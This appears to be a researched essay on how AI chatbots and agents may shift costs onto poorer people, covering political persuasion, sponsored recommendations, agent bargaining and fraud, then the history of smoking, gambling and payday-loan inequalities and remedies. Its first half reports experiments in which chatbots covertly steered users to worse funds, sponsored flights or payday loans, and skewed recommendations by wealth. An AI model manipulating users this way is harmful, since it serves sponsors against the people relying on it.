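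The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they simply told it to use information. A campaign could therefore drop the false claims without losing much persuasive power. Voters who know little about the subject would benefit most, since they have the most to learn from the true claims and are least likely to spot the false ones.

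In all three countries, the AIs that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts. In a commentary on the trials, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Vargiu and Nai suggest that political persuasion by AI can exploit gaps in what the models know. The difference in accuracy is between parties, but it would also become a difference between classes wherever poorer voters are more likely to talk to one side's chatbot than the other's.

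The same shift in opinion can have different consequences for different classes. Chen and colleagues' chatbots turned people against raising the minimum wage to $15. Someone who works full time at $7.25 an hour earns about $15,000 a year, and would earn about twice that under the proposal if she kept her job and her hours. If the increase would have eliminated her job, the chatbots' arguments worked in her favor. If not, she could miss out on about $16,000 a year because other people changed their minds, even if she has never talked to a chatbot.

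## Selling, steering and fraud

An AI that can persuade voters can also sell flights, loans and investment funds. An AI assistant can steer its user to a worse product, an AI agent can bargain badly for its owner, and criminals can use AI to deceive more people than they could alone. Richer people often lose more money in these ways, while poorer people tend to lose a larger share of their income.

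### An adviser that favours the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), at the University of Bayreuth, tested whether a chatbot can talk savers into a product that is worse for them whatever happens in the market. In the online experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, participants received 100 units of money in each of six periods, which they could convert into pounds at the end. They first decided how much to put into an index fund, which rises and falls with a whole market, and then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units on every payment and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units on every payment and 3% of the final value.

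Both providers earn the same return, so only the fees matter. The final balance is proportional to:

(payment − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee)

For someone who invests 100 units each period, this gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 with provider A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with provider B, so B is about 2% better. For someone who invests 45 units, A is about 3% better. The two are equal at 66.7 units.

Without advice, 64% of people chose the better provider. Others first talked to a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to favour one provider, chosen at random. Of these, 87% chose the better provider when the chatbot favoured it, and 34% did when it favoured the worse one. Human advisers with a bonus at stake had less influence, and 49% of people chose the better provider when an amateur adviser promoted the worse one. With professional financial advisers the figure was 38%, close to the chatbot's,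 though that group was small.

Revealing the conflict of interest did not help. In another version, investors knew that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank could profit from their choice. When this chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35% of them chose the better one.

Greubel and colleagues also found that investors who put more into the fund tended to score higher on a short financial literacy test and to be more willing to take risks.

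| Share choosing the better provider | Invested 67 units or more | Invested 66 units or less |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 88% | 28% |
| Chatbot promoted the better provider | 95% | 74% |
| Chatbot promoted the worse provider | 48% | 16% |

Good advice helped people most when they would otherwise have chosen badly, and bad advice did the most harm to those who would otherwise have chosen well. This is partly arithmetic, since a group in which only 28% choose well has little room to do worse. The groups also differ in more than knowledge, because many savers probably just look for the lowest management fee, which happens to be the right approach only for people who invest a lot.

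Among people whom a chatbot steered towards the worse provider, each extra correct answer on the four-question financial literacy test went with about a 5-percentage-point higher chance of choosing well. Financial knowledge therefore seems to protect people a little. A university degree made no detectable difference compared with A-levels. Graduates were an estimated 3 points more likely to choose well, but that figure could be off by about 12 points in either direction. About two-thirds of the participants had a degree and the average literacy score was 3.5 out of 4, so the results may not hold for people who know little about money.

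Small differences in fees add up over a lifetime. Someone who saves $200 a month for 30 years at 5% a year ends up with about $166,000. In a fund that charges half a percentage point more a year, she ends up with about $152,000. The loss is 9% however much she saves, so richer savers lose more dollars. A household with nothing to invest can't lose money this way, and is more at risk from a recommendation to take out a loan.

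### Sponsored recommendations

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from an online catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. On an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 27% chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, 61% chose one.

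Only 22% of the people whom the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias. The share choosing a sponsored book was lower, at 56%, in another group that received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label, but the difference could be due to chance. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had raised doubts about the other books or barely described them.

The readers lost little, since the books cost $10 or less, sponsorship was random, and people talked into a sponsored book were about as likely as anyone else to keep it when offered $1 instead. The main analysis did not compare people by income or education.

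Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models play a travel assistant on a website with sponsors. The models could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one for $500 to $700, and most favoured the sponsored flight. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on 12 models, ten of them new. They report that the original models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of users described as well off and 49% of those described as poorer. All ten new models also recommended it more often to the well-off users.

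Maier and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an old model, gave the sponsored recommendation to 10% to 15% of users with $500 and 88% to 93% of users with $200,000. Raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price made hardly any difference.

Richer users therefore face more steering, but they don't necessarily lose a larger share of their income. The sponsored flight costs about $750 more. If everyone follows the recommendation, richer users lose an average of $481 per booking and poorer users $365. Those losses are 0.3% of a $150,000 income and 1.2% of a $30,000 income. The shares would be equal if richer users booked nearly four times as many flights, which they may well do.

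Some sponsors mainly want customers who are short of money. Payday lenders make small loans that borrowers repay from their next wages. A common charge is $15 on a two-week loan of $100, an annual rate of about 390%. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders and then had a user describe money troubles. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted such loans in all 200 replies, and the ten other models did so in 96% of theirs. The researchers counted replies that named a lender or this type of loan, and a manual check suggested that very few of these were warnings. Both OpenAI models are old, and a newer one might refuse. Well-off people rarely need payday loans, so the cost of this kind of steering falls almost entirely on poorer people.

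Maier and colleagues also found an easy way for users to avoid being steered to more expensive flights. Asking the chatbot to put every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one cut the share of sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% in the ten newer models, and from 53% to zero in the two from OpenAI. This protects only people who know to ask. Maier and colleagues doubt that it would help someone in financial distress, who is unable to compare offers.

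### Steering without a sponsor

An assistant can also treat rich and poor users differently even when nobody pays it to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles and email of invented users and asked them to choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. The requests and options were identical for every user. Eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance.

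The models' recommendations changed more for wealthy users than for low-income users, compared with what the models recommended when they knew nothing about the user. On average, private information raised the price of the recommended flight by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for low-income users. It raised the price of the recommended insurance by $172 a month for wealthy users and lowered it by $14 for low-income users, though the $14 drop could be due to chance.

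Recommending a more expensive flight to a wealthy traveller isn't necessarily bad, since she may want a better seat, but it clearly is if she has asked for the cheapest one. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users, compared with $128 for low-income users. The gap was only about $20 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Setting a maximum price removed most of the gap in the more capable models, but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

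Poorer users could also lose out by hearing less about better options. Wealthier users got recommendations for insurance with more comprehensive cover and lower deductibles, the amount a patient pays before the insurer does. They also got higher-ranked graduate programmes, while low-income users got more fully funded ones. A cheap plan suits someone who rarely sees a doctor but could be expensive for someone with diabetes. Priyanshu and colleagues measured the price and type of the recommendations, not whether users would have been better off with them, and the study had no real users.

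### Who sees advertising in chatbots

Companies have begun to sell advertising around AI answers. Maier and colleagues report that Google extended advertising to the AI summaries on its desktop search pages in May 2025, and that OpenAI began a trial in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI announced that the trial would cover the free version and the $8 plan, while subscribers to more expensive plans would see no ads. It said it would label ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says.

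If OpenAI keeps to that, its adverts are more like the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, which hardly changed what people chose, than the persuasive one. The persuasion experiments show what could happen if a company told its model to sell.

Most ChatGPT users in every class are on the free version. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Richer US adults use ChatGPT more, according to surveys, and are about twice as likely to pay for an AI service, according to card records. Even if everyone who pays had an advert-free version of ChatGPT, about 20% of adults in households with incomes under $50,000 and 32% of those in households with incomes of $100,000 or more would still be weekly users of a version that can carry adverts.

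Adverts can reach a larger share of richer adults because more of them use ChatGPT. Among users, about nine in ten poorer people are on a version with adverts, slightly more than among richer people. These figures are rough because the surveys and card records use different income groups. They also leave out subscriptions provided by employers, which would move more of the richer group away from advertising.

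Social class may have more effect on which adverts people see than on whether they see any. Lower-class users ask chatbots how to reduce their debts, while upper-class users ask when to buy a house. If advertisers can match adverts to these questions, lower-class users will see more offers of loans.

### Agents that bargain badly

An AI agent can also negotiate a price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace the company set up for 69 of its employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then bargained for them with no further human involvement. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

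Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The participants did not know this.

The people with Opus made about two more deals each than the people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large for goods with an average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

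The owners of the weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In real markets, people usually find out they got a bad price by comparing it with what somebody else paid. When an agent handles the whole negotiation, they have much less chance to compare. People who don't notice a loss also don't complain or switch to a better agent.

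The experiment can't show how such losses would differ by class, because Anthropic assigned the models at random among its own staff. Outside the company, the better agent would probably go to people who pay for it or whose employers do. If the 12% disadvantage for Haiku buyers carried over to a $10,000 used car, it would cost the buyer $1,200, or 4% of a $30,000 income. That is a big assumption, since bargaining with a colleague over ping-pong balls is very different from buying a car.

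The gap in agent strength between consumers and companies may matter more than the gap between rich and poor consumers. Few people of any class pay for AI, while a car dealer or landlord who negotiates every day has good reason to buy the strongest agent. Even a weak agent could still help someone who hates haggling or can't take an afternoon off work to visit three dealers, but Anthropic did not compare its agents with people bargaining for themselves.

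Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its results. If that holds generally, a user's skill in giving instructions matters less than which model she has, so income would matter more than education. But Anthropic notes that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's demographic characteristics and instructions affected their agents' results.

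### How much fraud involves AI

Criminals can use AI to write convincing messages, imitate people and keep up many conversations at once. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports from the public in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). Losses had also risen in 2024, to $12.5 billion, because more people lost money, not because more people reported fraud. The FTC found that 38% of people who reported a fraud that year had lost money to it, compared with 27% in 2023. More convincing scams could explain this, but so could a change in who reports fraud.

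*Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites an estimate by law enforcement agencies that only 2% to 6.7% of fraud victims report the crime. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that the FTC, allowing for underreporting, has estimated that fraud cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. That is nearly 16 times the losses reported that year, and small changes in the assumed reporting rate would change the estimate a lot.

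AI's part in these losses is harder to measure. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that AI-enabled fraud took $6.3 billion in 2025, a figure scaled up from complaints to the FBI. That is about 4% of its $148 billion estimate for all online crime. The true share could be much higher, because victims often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote to them. But some victims of AI-enabled fraud would have lost their money to an ordinary scam anyway, so the losses that AI adds may be smaller than the total for AI-enabled fraud.

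### Who loses most to fraud

Population surveys are a better guide than complaints to how fraud varies by class, because they include victims who told nobody. In the Federal Reserve's survey, lower-income adults were somewhat more likely to experience fraud, but those who lost money typically lost fewer dollars. The median loss was still about 1.3% of an income of $30,000, compared with 0.4% of an income of $150,000. For the worst-hit tenth of victims, the loss was at least 16% of the lower income and 8% of the higher. These figures include fraud with and without AI.

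Complaint data overstate the share of fraud victims who are better off. Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC, has compared complaints with records of victims from law-enforcement cases, and his work suggests that victims in poorer areas are less likely to complain. They may not know which agency to contact, or may not expect it to help.

Differences in how often victims complain can badly distort comparisons of fraud losses. In a hypothetical example, a poor area and a rich area each have 1,000 victims, who lose $400 each in the poor area and $600 each in the rich one. True losses are 1.5 times as high in the rich area. If 2% of victims complain in the poor area and 6% in the rich one, reported losses are $8,000 and $36,000, which is 4.5 times as high in the rich area. An agency that used these reports to decide where to send investigators or warnings would neglect the poor area.

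Some frauds hit wealthier people harder. Investment scams made up about half of the losses reported to the FTC in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, and a victim needs money to invest. Other scammers persuade people to move their savings to protect the money from a fake threat. In these scams, the victim's available funds are often the only limit on the loss, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*.

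Losses like these can be heavier for the better off, even as a share of income. A retired couple with $300,000 in savings and an income of $60,000 could lose all their savings to one scam, which is five years' income. A cleaner with $3,000 in savings and an income of $30,000 would lose about five weeks' income. The couple may be too old to earn the money back, but the cleaner may be less able to pay next month's rent.

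AI could shift more fraud towards people with little money by making each attempt cheaper. Suppose a scam costs a criminal $50 in labor per target and works on one target in 100. He has to take $5,000 from each victim to break even, so he needs people with savings. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents, he breaks even at $50, and almost anyone becomes worth targeting. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and complaint data would be slow to reveal it, because many of the new victims would live in areas where people complain least.

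## How the costs of earlier harmful products settled on poorer people, and what reduced them

Chatbots that sell, persuade or keep people company are too new for anyone to know whom they will harm most in the long run, but the record for cigarettes goes back seventy years. In the early 1950s, American college graduates smoked about as much as people who had left school early. Graduates now smoke far less. Gambling and payday lending also harm poorer people more, though for partly different reasons.

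Governments have tried to limit these harms with warnings, taxes, bans and price caps. Most of the research on who benefited is about smoking. Some measures seem to have helped poorer people most, while others probably widened the gap between them and richer people.

### How smoking moved down the social scale

In the early 1950s, scientists published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Disparities* (2007), the sociologist Bruce Link used opinion polls to trace what Americans did next.

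| Years | Smokers, under 12 years of school | Smokers, 16 years or more | Believed smoking causes lung cancer, under 12 years | Believed it, 16 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 43.2% | 45.5% | 41.0% | 46.3% |
| 1969–1972 | 40.5% | 34.4% | 62.8% | 84.7% |
| 1977–1985 | 38.0% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 92.4% |
| 1990–1999 | 32.2% | 14.6% | 86.6% | 96.8% |

In 1954 most people at every level of education had heard that cigarettes might cause cancer, but fewer than half believed it. The most educated smoked slightly more than the least educated at the time, but by the 1990s they were less than half as likely to smoke as the least educated.

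Differences in belief about whether smoking causes lung cancer explain only part of the gap in smoking. The gap in belief was widest around 1970, at 22 points, and had halved by the 1990s, while the gap in smoking kept growing. In the 1990s about 13% of the least educated did not believe that smoking causes lung cancer. Even if all of them smoked, about three-fifths of the smokers in that group would still have known the risk.

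These polls are years apart, so they can't show what caused the change. Aizer and Stroud (2010), in *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health*, studied smoking before and after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on it, which made front pages across the country. They used records of about 50,000 pregnant women who went to one of 12 city hospitals between 1959 and 1966. Before the report, women who hadn't finished high school were about 5 percentage points more likely to smoke than women who had. By 1966 the gap was close to 10 points. The average number of cigarettes barely changed, which would have suggested that the report had no effect, but this was because the more educated women had cut down while the less educated had begun to smoke more.

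Blood tests on some of the women showed the same pattern, so educated women had not simply become less willing to admit to smoking. Aizer and Stroud found no similar break in 1964 between richer and poorer women, or between women with higher and lower IQ scores. Neighbours seem to have mattered too. In the cities most segregated by education, four extra years of schooling went with a drop of nearly 4 points in smoking after the report, compared with less than 1 point in more mixed cities.

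In Britain, too, people with more schooling cut down after the Royal College of Physicians published its report on smoking in 1962, according to *Smoking, Information and Education*. Owning a television made no difference, even though it made the news easier to hear. Educated people may have been better at using the information, not just more likely to come across it.

Smoking is now much rarer in every group. Fortune (2026) reports that 42% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s and 9% in 2025. *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026) breaks down the 2024 rate of 9.9%.

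| Adults in 2024 | Share who smoked cigarettes |
|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 15.5% |
| High school equivalency certificate (GED) | 28.7% |
| High school diploma | 13.8% |
| Some college, no degree | 9.9% |
| Two-year degree | 10.9% |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.2% |
| Graduate degree | 2.9% |
| Income below twice the poverty line | 15.8% |
| Income two to four times the poverty line | 10.8% |
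| Income at least four times the poverty line | 5.6% |

Smoking doesn't decline smoothly with education. People with a GED, an exam for those who left high school early, smoke almost twice as much as people with no qualification. Whatever disrupted their schooling may also have made them more likely to smoke.

Since 1974, the class gap in smoking has narrowed in percentage points but widened as a ratio. In that year, 43.7% of adults without a high school diploma smoked, compared with 27.2% of those with a bachelor's degree, according to the CDC, the federal public-health agency. The gap fell from 16.5 points then to about 11 points in Agaku's 2024 figures. Over the same period, people without a diploma went from being 1.6 times as likely to smoke as those with a bachelor's degree to 3.7 times as likely. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover slightly different age groups.

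The smoking gap between more and less educated pregnant women grew until the 1980s, then shrank back to about its 1960s size. Aizer and Stroud found that each extra year of education went with 0.21 fewer cigarettes a day in 1969, 0.48 fewer in 1980 and 0.14 fewer in 2006. Part of the narrowing after 1980 was bound to happen as fewer pregnant women smoked. *Changes in the Education-Health Gradient Within U.S. States, 1993–2019* found that smoking had recently helped to narrow the health gap between education groups in 23 of 41 states, though other factors outweighed this in all of them.

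Smoking rates among less educated Americans vary widely by place. The American Cancer Society's *Current cigarette smoking prevalence among US adults 25 years and older* reports 2024 rates from 12% to 54% among people who didn't finish high school, depending on where they live. Some of the extremes may come from small samples, but a range that wide suggests that local prices, rules and habits matter a great deal.

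### Why better-off people escape first

In Rhode Island in 1865, infants in taxpaying families died at half the rate of other infants. Many people at the time died of diseases such as cholera and tuberculosis, which spread through dirty water and crowded housing. Those diseases have almost disappeared from rich countries, yet poorer people still die younger, now mostly of heart disease and cancer.

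Link and Phelan (1995), in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, offer a theory of why the health gap between classes survives even when the diseases change. They call class a "fundamental cause" of disease because money, knowledge, power, prestige and useful contacts help people avoid almost any danger. A rich family could leave town during a cholera epidemic, and its descendants can pay for good food and a good cardiologist. These resources don't help against a danger that nobody understands, but once people learn how to avoid it, those with the most resources do so first, and a gap opens.

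Smoking fits this well. In 1954 few people were convinced that cigarettes were dangerous, so education gave little protection. Later, an office worker was more likely than a labourer to have a doctor who told her to quit smoking and colleagues who were quitting too.

The theory predicts that class should matter more for deaths that people know how to prevent. Link describes a study that followed more than 350,000 Americans for nine years. Two doctors rated how preventable each cause of death was. Among people aged 45 to 64, 8.2% of those with less than 12 years of schooling died of highly preventable causes, such as lung cancer and heart disease, compared with 4.1% of those with 16 years or more. For causes that medicine could do little about, such as brain cancer, the figures were 2.1% and 1.8%.

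*No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* reports that monks from different class backgrounds, who live in much the same way, also live about equally long. We would expect this if resources protect people, because monks cannot use their own.

The theory can be hard to disprove. Phelan, Link and Tehranifar (2010), in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities*, admit that women live longer than men despite generally having fewer resources, and suggest that men sometimes risk their health to seem masculine. That may be true, but a theory that can explain away any exception after the fact doesn't predict much. Phelan and colleagues say that researchers should identify goals that compete with health in advance.

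Aizer and Stroud offer the simpler explanation that news reaches less educated people later, so a gap opens when the news comes out and shrinks as it spreads. The pregnancy figures support this. The figures for adults in general fit Link and Phelan's theory better, because less educated people's beliefs had largely caught up by the 1990s, but they were still far more likely to smoke.

Which of these explanations is correct affects what a government should do. If the gap is only a delay, spreading the news faster will close it. If it comes from unequal resources, people who already know the risk will need something other than information.

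Some gaps between richer and poorer people close quickly because of how a remedy reaches people. Phelan and colleagues compare the polio vaccine with the Pap test for cervical cancer. Better-off people got the vaccine first, but the United States soon distributed it so widely that both polio and the gap nearly vanished. The Pap test dates from the 1940s, but women with more resources are still more likely to have one.

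### Gambling and household debt

Gambling has no equivalent of the 1964 report, and studies of it have only recently tracked people's finances on a large scale. The best evidence comes from sports betting in the US, where 38 states have legalised it since 2018. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Americans bet more than $150 billion on sports in 2024 and more than 95% of legal bets since 2018 have been online.

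States legalised sports betting at different times, so researchers can compare people's finances before and after, using states without legal betting as a control. Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio did this with credit records for 7 million adults. Average credit scores fell slightly, and in states that allowed online betting the likelihood of filing for bankruptcy rose 25% to 30% over the following years. The Regulatory Review's *The Consequences of America’s Big Bet on Sports Gambling* reports that this study and one other found harm particularly among people with low incomes or low savings.

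The New York Fed (2026), a regional arm of the US central bank, found that about 3% of the population took up betting after legalisation, and the share of people behind on their debts rose by about 0.3 percentage points. If the whole increase came from new bettors, about one in ten of them fell behind because of betting. The true figure could be lower, because some of the people who fell behind may have been bettors' spouses. Bloomberg Law's *Credit Problems Jump After Betting Is Legalized, Fed Study Finds* (2026) reports that among people under 40, the share at least 90 days late on a credit card payment rose by 7.9%.

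Betting may also leave some families short of food. *Legal Sports Betting Linked To Food Insecurity, Study Finds* describes a National Bureau of Economic Research study of nine states that legalised both online and in-person betting between 2021 and 2023. Working-age adults without a college degree became less likely to have enough to eat after legalisation.

These studies share a weakness. States that legalise betting may differ in other ways that affect debt, and many households were coming under financial strain in these years anyway. The New York Fed's results are more convincing because betting also rose in places where it was not legal but was legal nearby, by about 15% of the increase in the counties where it was legal. A local economic change that coincided with a state's new law would be less likely to produce that pattern.

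The same stake is a much heavier burden for a poorer bettor. CBS News, citing New York Fed data, reports that bettors deposited an average of $1,250 a quarter in 2025, up from about $500 five years earlier. At that rate, a bettor deposits $5,000 a year, which is 17% of a $30,000 income and 3% of a $150,000 income. Bettors win back some of the money, so their losses are smaller than their deposits, and richer people probably deposit more.

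Companies can also concentrate harm in poorer areas by putting more of their products there. British betting shops installed fixed-odds betting terminals, machines that offered fast games such as roulette. The law limited each shop to four machines, so a company that wanted more in an area had to open more shops, and betting shops were more common in deprived areas. People living there would walk past the machines more often than people in rich suburbs, even if they were no more interested in gambling.

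### Payday loans

Unlike smoking, payday lending never had many rich customers. People who can borrow on a credit card or use savings have no reason to pay $15 to borrow $100 for two weeks. The danger isn't hidden either, since the lender states the charge.

Most of the harm from payday loans comes from repeated borrowing. Someone who borrows $400 and can't repay it from her next wages can pay another $60 to delay repayment for two weeks. If she pays that fee eight times, she has spent $480 in 16 weeks and still owes $400. On a credit card at 25% a year, the same debt would have cost her about $31 in interest.

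Teaching a poor borrower about interest rates would help only if she had somewhere cheaper to borrow. In Link and Phelan's terms, she lacks money rather than knowledge. An information campaign would most help people who have another option they haven't noticed, and they are probably not the poorest borrowers.

### The steps that repeat

Cigarettes became popular with people of every class. After scientists showed that they were harmful, better-off people quit or never started, and companies had a growing reason to market to the people who still smoked.

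The last stage can happen without anyone setting out to exploit poor people. In 2024 people with low incomes were 2.8 times as likely to smoke as people with high incomes, so a cigarette poster in a poor neighbourhood would reach nearly three times as many smokers per passer-by as one in a rich neighbourhood. But some companies deliberately targeted poorer people. Internal documents made public through lawsuits describe coupons and discount brands designed to appeal to women on low incomes.

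Sports betting in the US is only partway through the first stage, since few people bet, and has barely begun the second. There is no sign yet that richer bettors are leaving. Poorer bettors already seem to suffer more, because they have less money to absorb the losses. Payday lending served people with few alternatives from the start, whereas smoking ended up with such customers. So costs can settle on poorer people without all four stages, either because they are the only customers or because the same loss hurts them more.

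Smoking also shows that the group that uses a product most today may not be the group it harms most later. In Aizer and Stroud's hospital records from around 1960, women with higher incomes smoked more than women with lower ones. Chatbot use also rises with income now. But cigarettes had little practical use, so smokers lost little by giving them up, whereas chatbots are useful at work. Better-off users may therefore keep using chatbots and pay for safer versions, such as ones without adverts.

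### What reviews of the remedies found

A public-health measure can improve everyone's health and still widen the gap between classes if better-off people benefit more, which researchers call an intervention-generated inequality. Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues looked for examples in 12 earlier reviews of public-health measures in rich countries (*What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, 2013). They found some evidence that media campaigns and workplace smoking bans widened gaps. Tobacco price rises, free supplies and changes to working conditions, such as giving employees more control over their work, tended to narrow them.

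There is much more evidence on smoking than on any other product. Brown, Platt and Amos reviewed studies up to early 2013, and *Impact of population tobacco control interventions on socioeconomic inequalities in smoking* (Smith, Hill and Amos, 2020) added those published from 2013 to 2018. Both reviews sorted the results by whether a tobacco control measure had more effect on poorer or richer people, measuring class by income, education, occupation or neighbourhood.

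| Measure | Review | More effect on poorer people | More effect on richer people | No difference, mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and tax rises | Brown and colleagues | 14 | 4 | 9 |
| | Smith and colleagues | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Help with quitting | Brown and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| | Smith and colleagues | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Media campaigns | Brown and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| | Smith and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 9 |
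| Smoke-free rules | Brown and colleagues | 3 | 25 | 16 |
| | Smith and colleagues | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Controls on sales and marketing | Brown and colleagues | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| | Smith and colleagues | 1 | 4 | 10 |

A table like this can't show how large an effect is, and it gives weak and strong studies equal weight. Smith and colleagues found that only 24 of the 82 analyses in their review had enough participants to detect class differences in every comparison. More than half of the results were mixed or unclear, and they concluded that the extra research had not made the picture clearer.

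Price and tax increases have the most consistent record of narrowing class gaps in smoking. An extra dollar matters more to a poorer smoker, so she has a stronger reason to quit. But the result depends on how class is measured. Lorenc and colleagues cite a review in which price rises narrowed gaps by income and occupation but widened them by education. One reason may be that some smokers with little schooling earn enough not to mind the extra dollar. Higher prices don't always narrow gaps by income, either. Cigarette prices in France doubled between 1980 and 2000, and over those years the richest households cut their spending on tobacco sharply while the poorest 30% spent as much as before.

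Poorer smokers are less likely to succeed when they try to quit, so a service that reached all classes equally would widen the gap in smoking between rich and poor. Brown and colleagues found that national stop-smoking services could make up for this by reaching a larger share of poor smokers. As an invented example, suppose a service signs up 10% of poor smokers and 5% of rich ones, and 10% of the poor clients and 15% of the rich ones quit. It would then help 1% of poor smokers quit, compared with 0.75% of rich ones.

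The two bodies of evidence disagree about media campaigns. Lorenc and colleagues, drawing on a review of 18 smoking studies, worry that campaigns in particular widen the gap between richer and poorer people. Brown and colleagues found as many results favouring poorer people as richer ones. Design may explain some of the difference. In one study, a national campaign about folic acid, which women take to prevent birth defects, widened the gap, but there was no class difference once the campaign added a part aimed at particular groups.

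**Smoke-free rules.** Smith and colleagues explain that the early results for these rules, which look the worst for poorer people in the table, depended mainly on how much the rules covered. National laws that banned smoking in all workplaces and indoor public places mostly narrowed gaps or left them unchanged. The results that were worse for poorer people came from voluntary, partial and regional bans. An office is more likely than a building site or a bar to adopt a ban by choice, so voluntary rules protect better-paid workers first. In the US the gap in protection between occupations shrank between 2003 and 2011 as workplace bans became more common.

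Reviewers can also read the same evidence differently. Lorenc and colleagues list workplace smoking bans as widening gaps between classes, based on six studies in a 2008 review by Thomas, Fayter and colleagues, *Population tobacco control interventions and their effects on social inequalities in smoking*. Thomas and colleagues, who reviewed 84 studies of all kinds of tobacco control measures, reported no strong evidence that workplace restrictions affected classes differently.

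**Advertising bans.** Nobody has good evidence on how advertising bans affect different classes. Lorenc and colleagues found no data on this for tobacco, and the studies of marketing controls in the table mostly cover packaging and health warnings. A few recent ones looked at rules about where shops could sell tobacco. When some American states and cities stopped pharmacies from selling it, how the effect differed by class depended on which neighbourhoods had the pharmacies.

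### Limits on stakes and interest

Some limits on gambling and lending were built into the products themselves. Until April 2019, players of fixed-odds terminals in British betting shops could stake up to £100 on a spin every 20 seconds. In roulette with a single zero, the house keeps on average one thirty-seventh of every stake, so someone who always bet the maximum would lose about £490 an hour. The government then cut the maximum stake to £2, which reduced that loss to about £10 an hour.

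The limit protects players without requiring them to read, remember or resist anything. It probably helped most in the areas with the most machines. But it applied only to machines in shops, and in 2019 no similar limit covered online slot games, so gamblers could switch to their phones. The full effect on poorer households depends on how many gamblers switched.

In the US, the Military Lending Act of 2006 capped the annual interest on payday loans to service members and their families at 36%. A lender who had charged $15 for a two-week loan of $100 could then charge only about $1.38. That hardly covers the cost of checking a borrower's details, so in practice a cap at this level ends the loans instead of making them cheaper.

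Military families have steady pay and can get emergency loans from charities set up for them. A civilian whose hours change every week may have neither, so a cap that works for soldiers could be harder on her.

### Why measures that need effort tend to widen gaps

People have to do several things before advice helps them. A smoker has to notice a warning, believe it, try to quit and stick with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of better-off smokers and 60% of poorer smokers get through each of these four steps. Because the differences multiply, about 41% of the better-off smokers would quit but only 13% of the poorer ones, a threefold gap.

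Phelan and colleagues recommend measures that, like air bags, protect people without requiring them to do anything. Their examples include adding folic acid to grain instead of telling women to take supplements, and making landlords remove lead paint instead of warning parents to watch their toddlers. Without enforcement, a rule protects only tenants who are able to complain, and Phelan and colleagues point out that landlords in poor areas may need closer inspection because lead paint is more common there.

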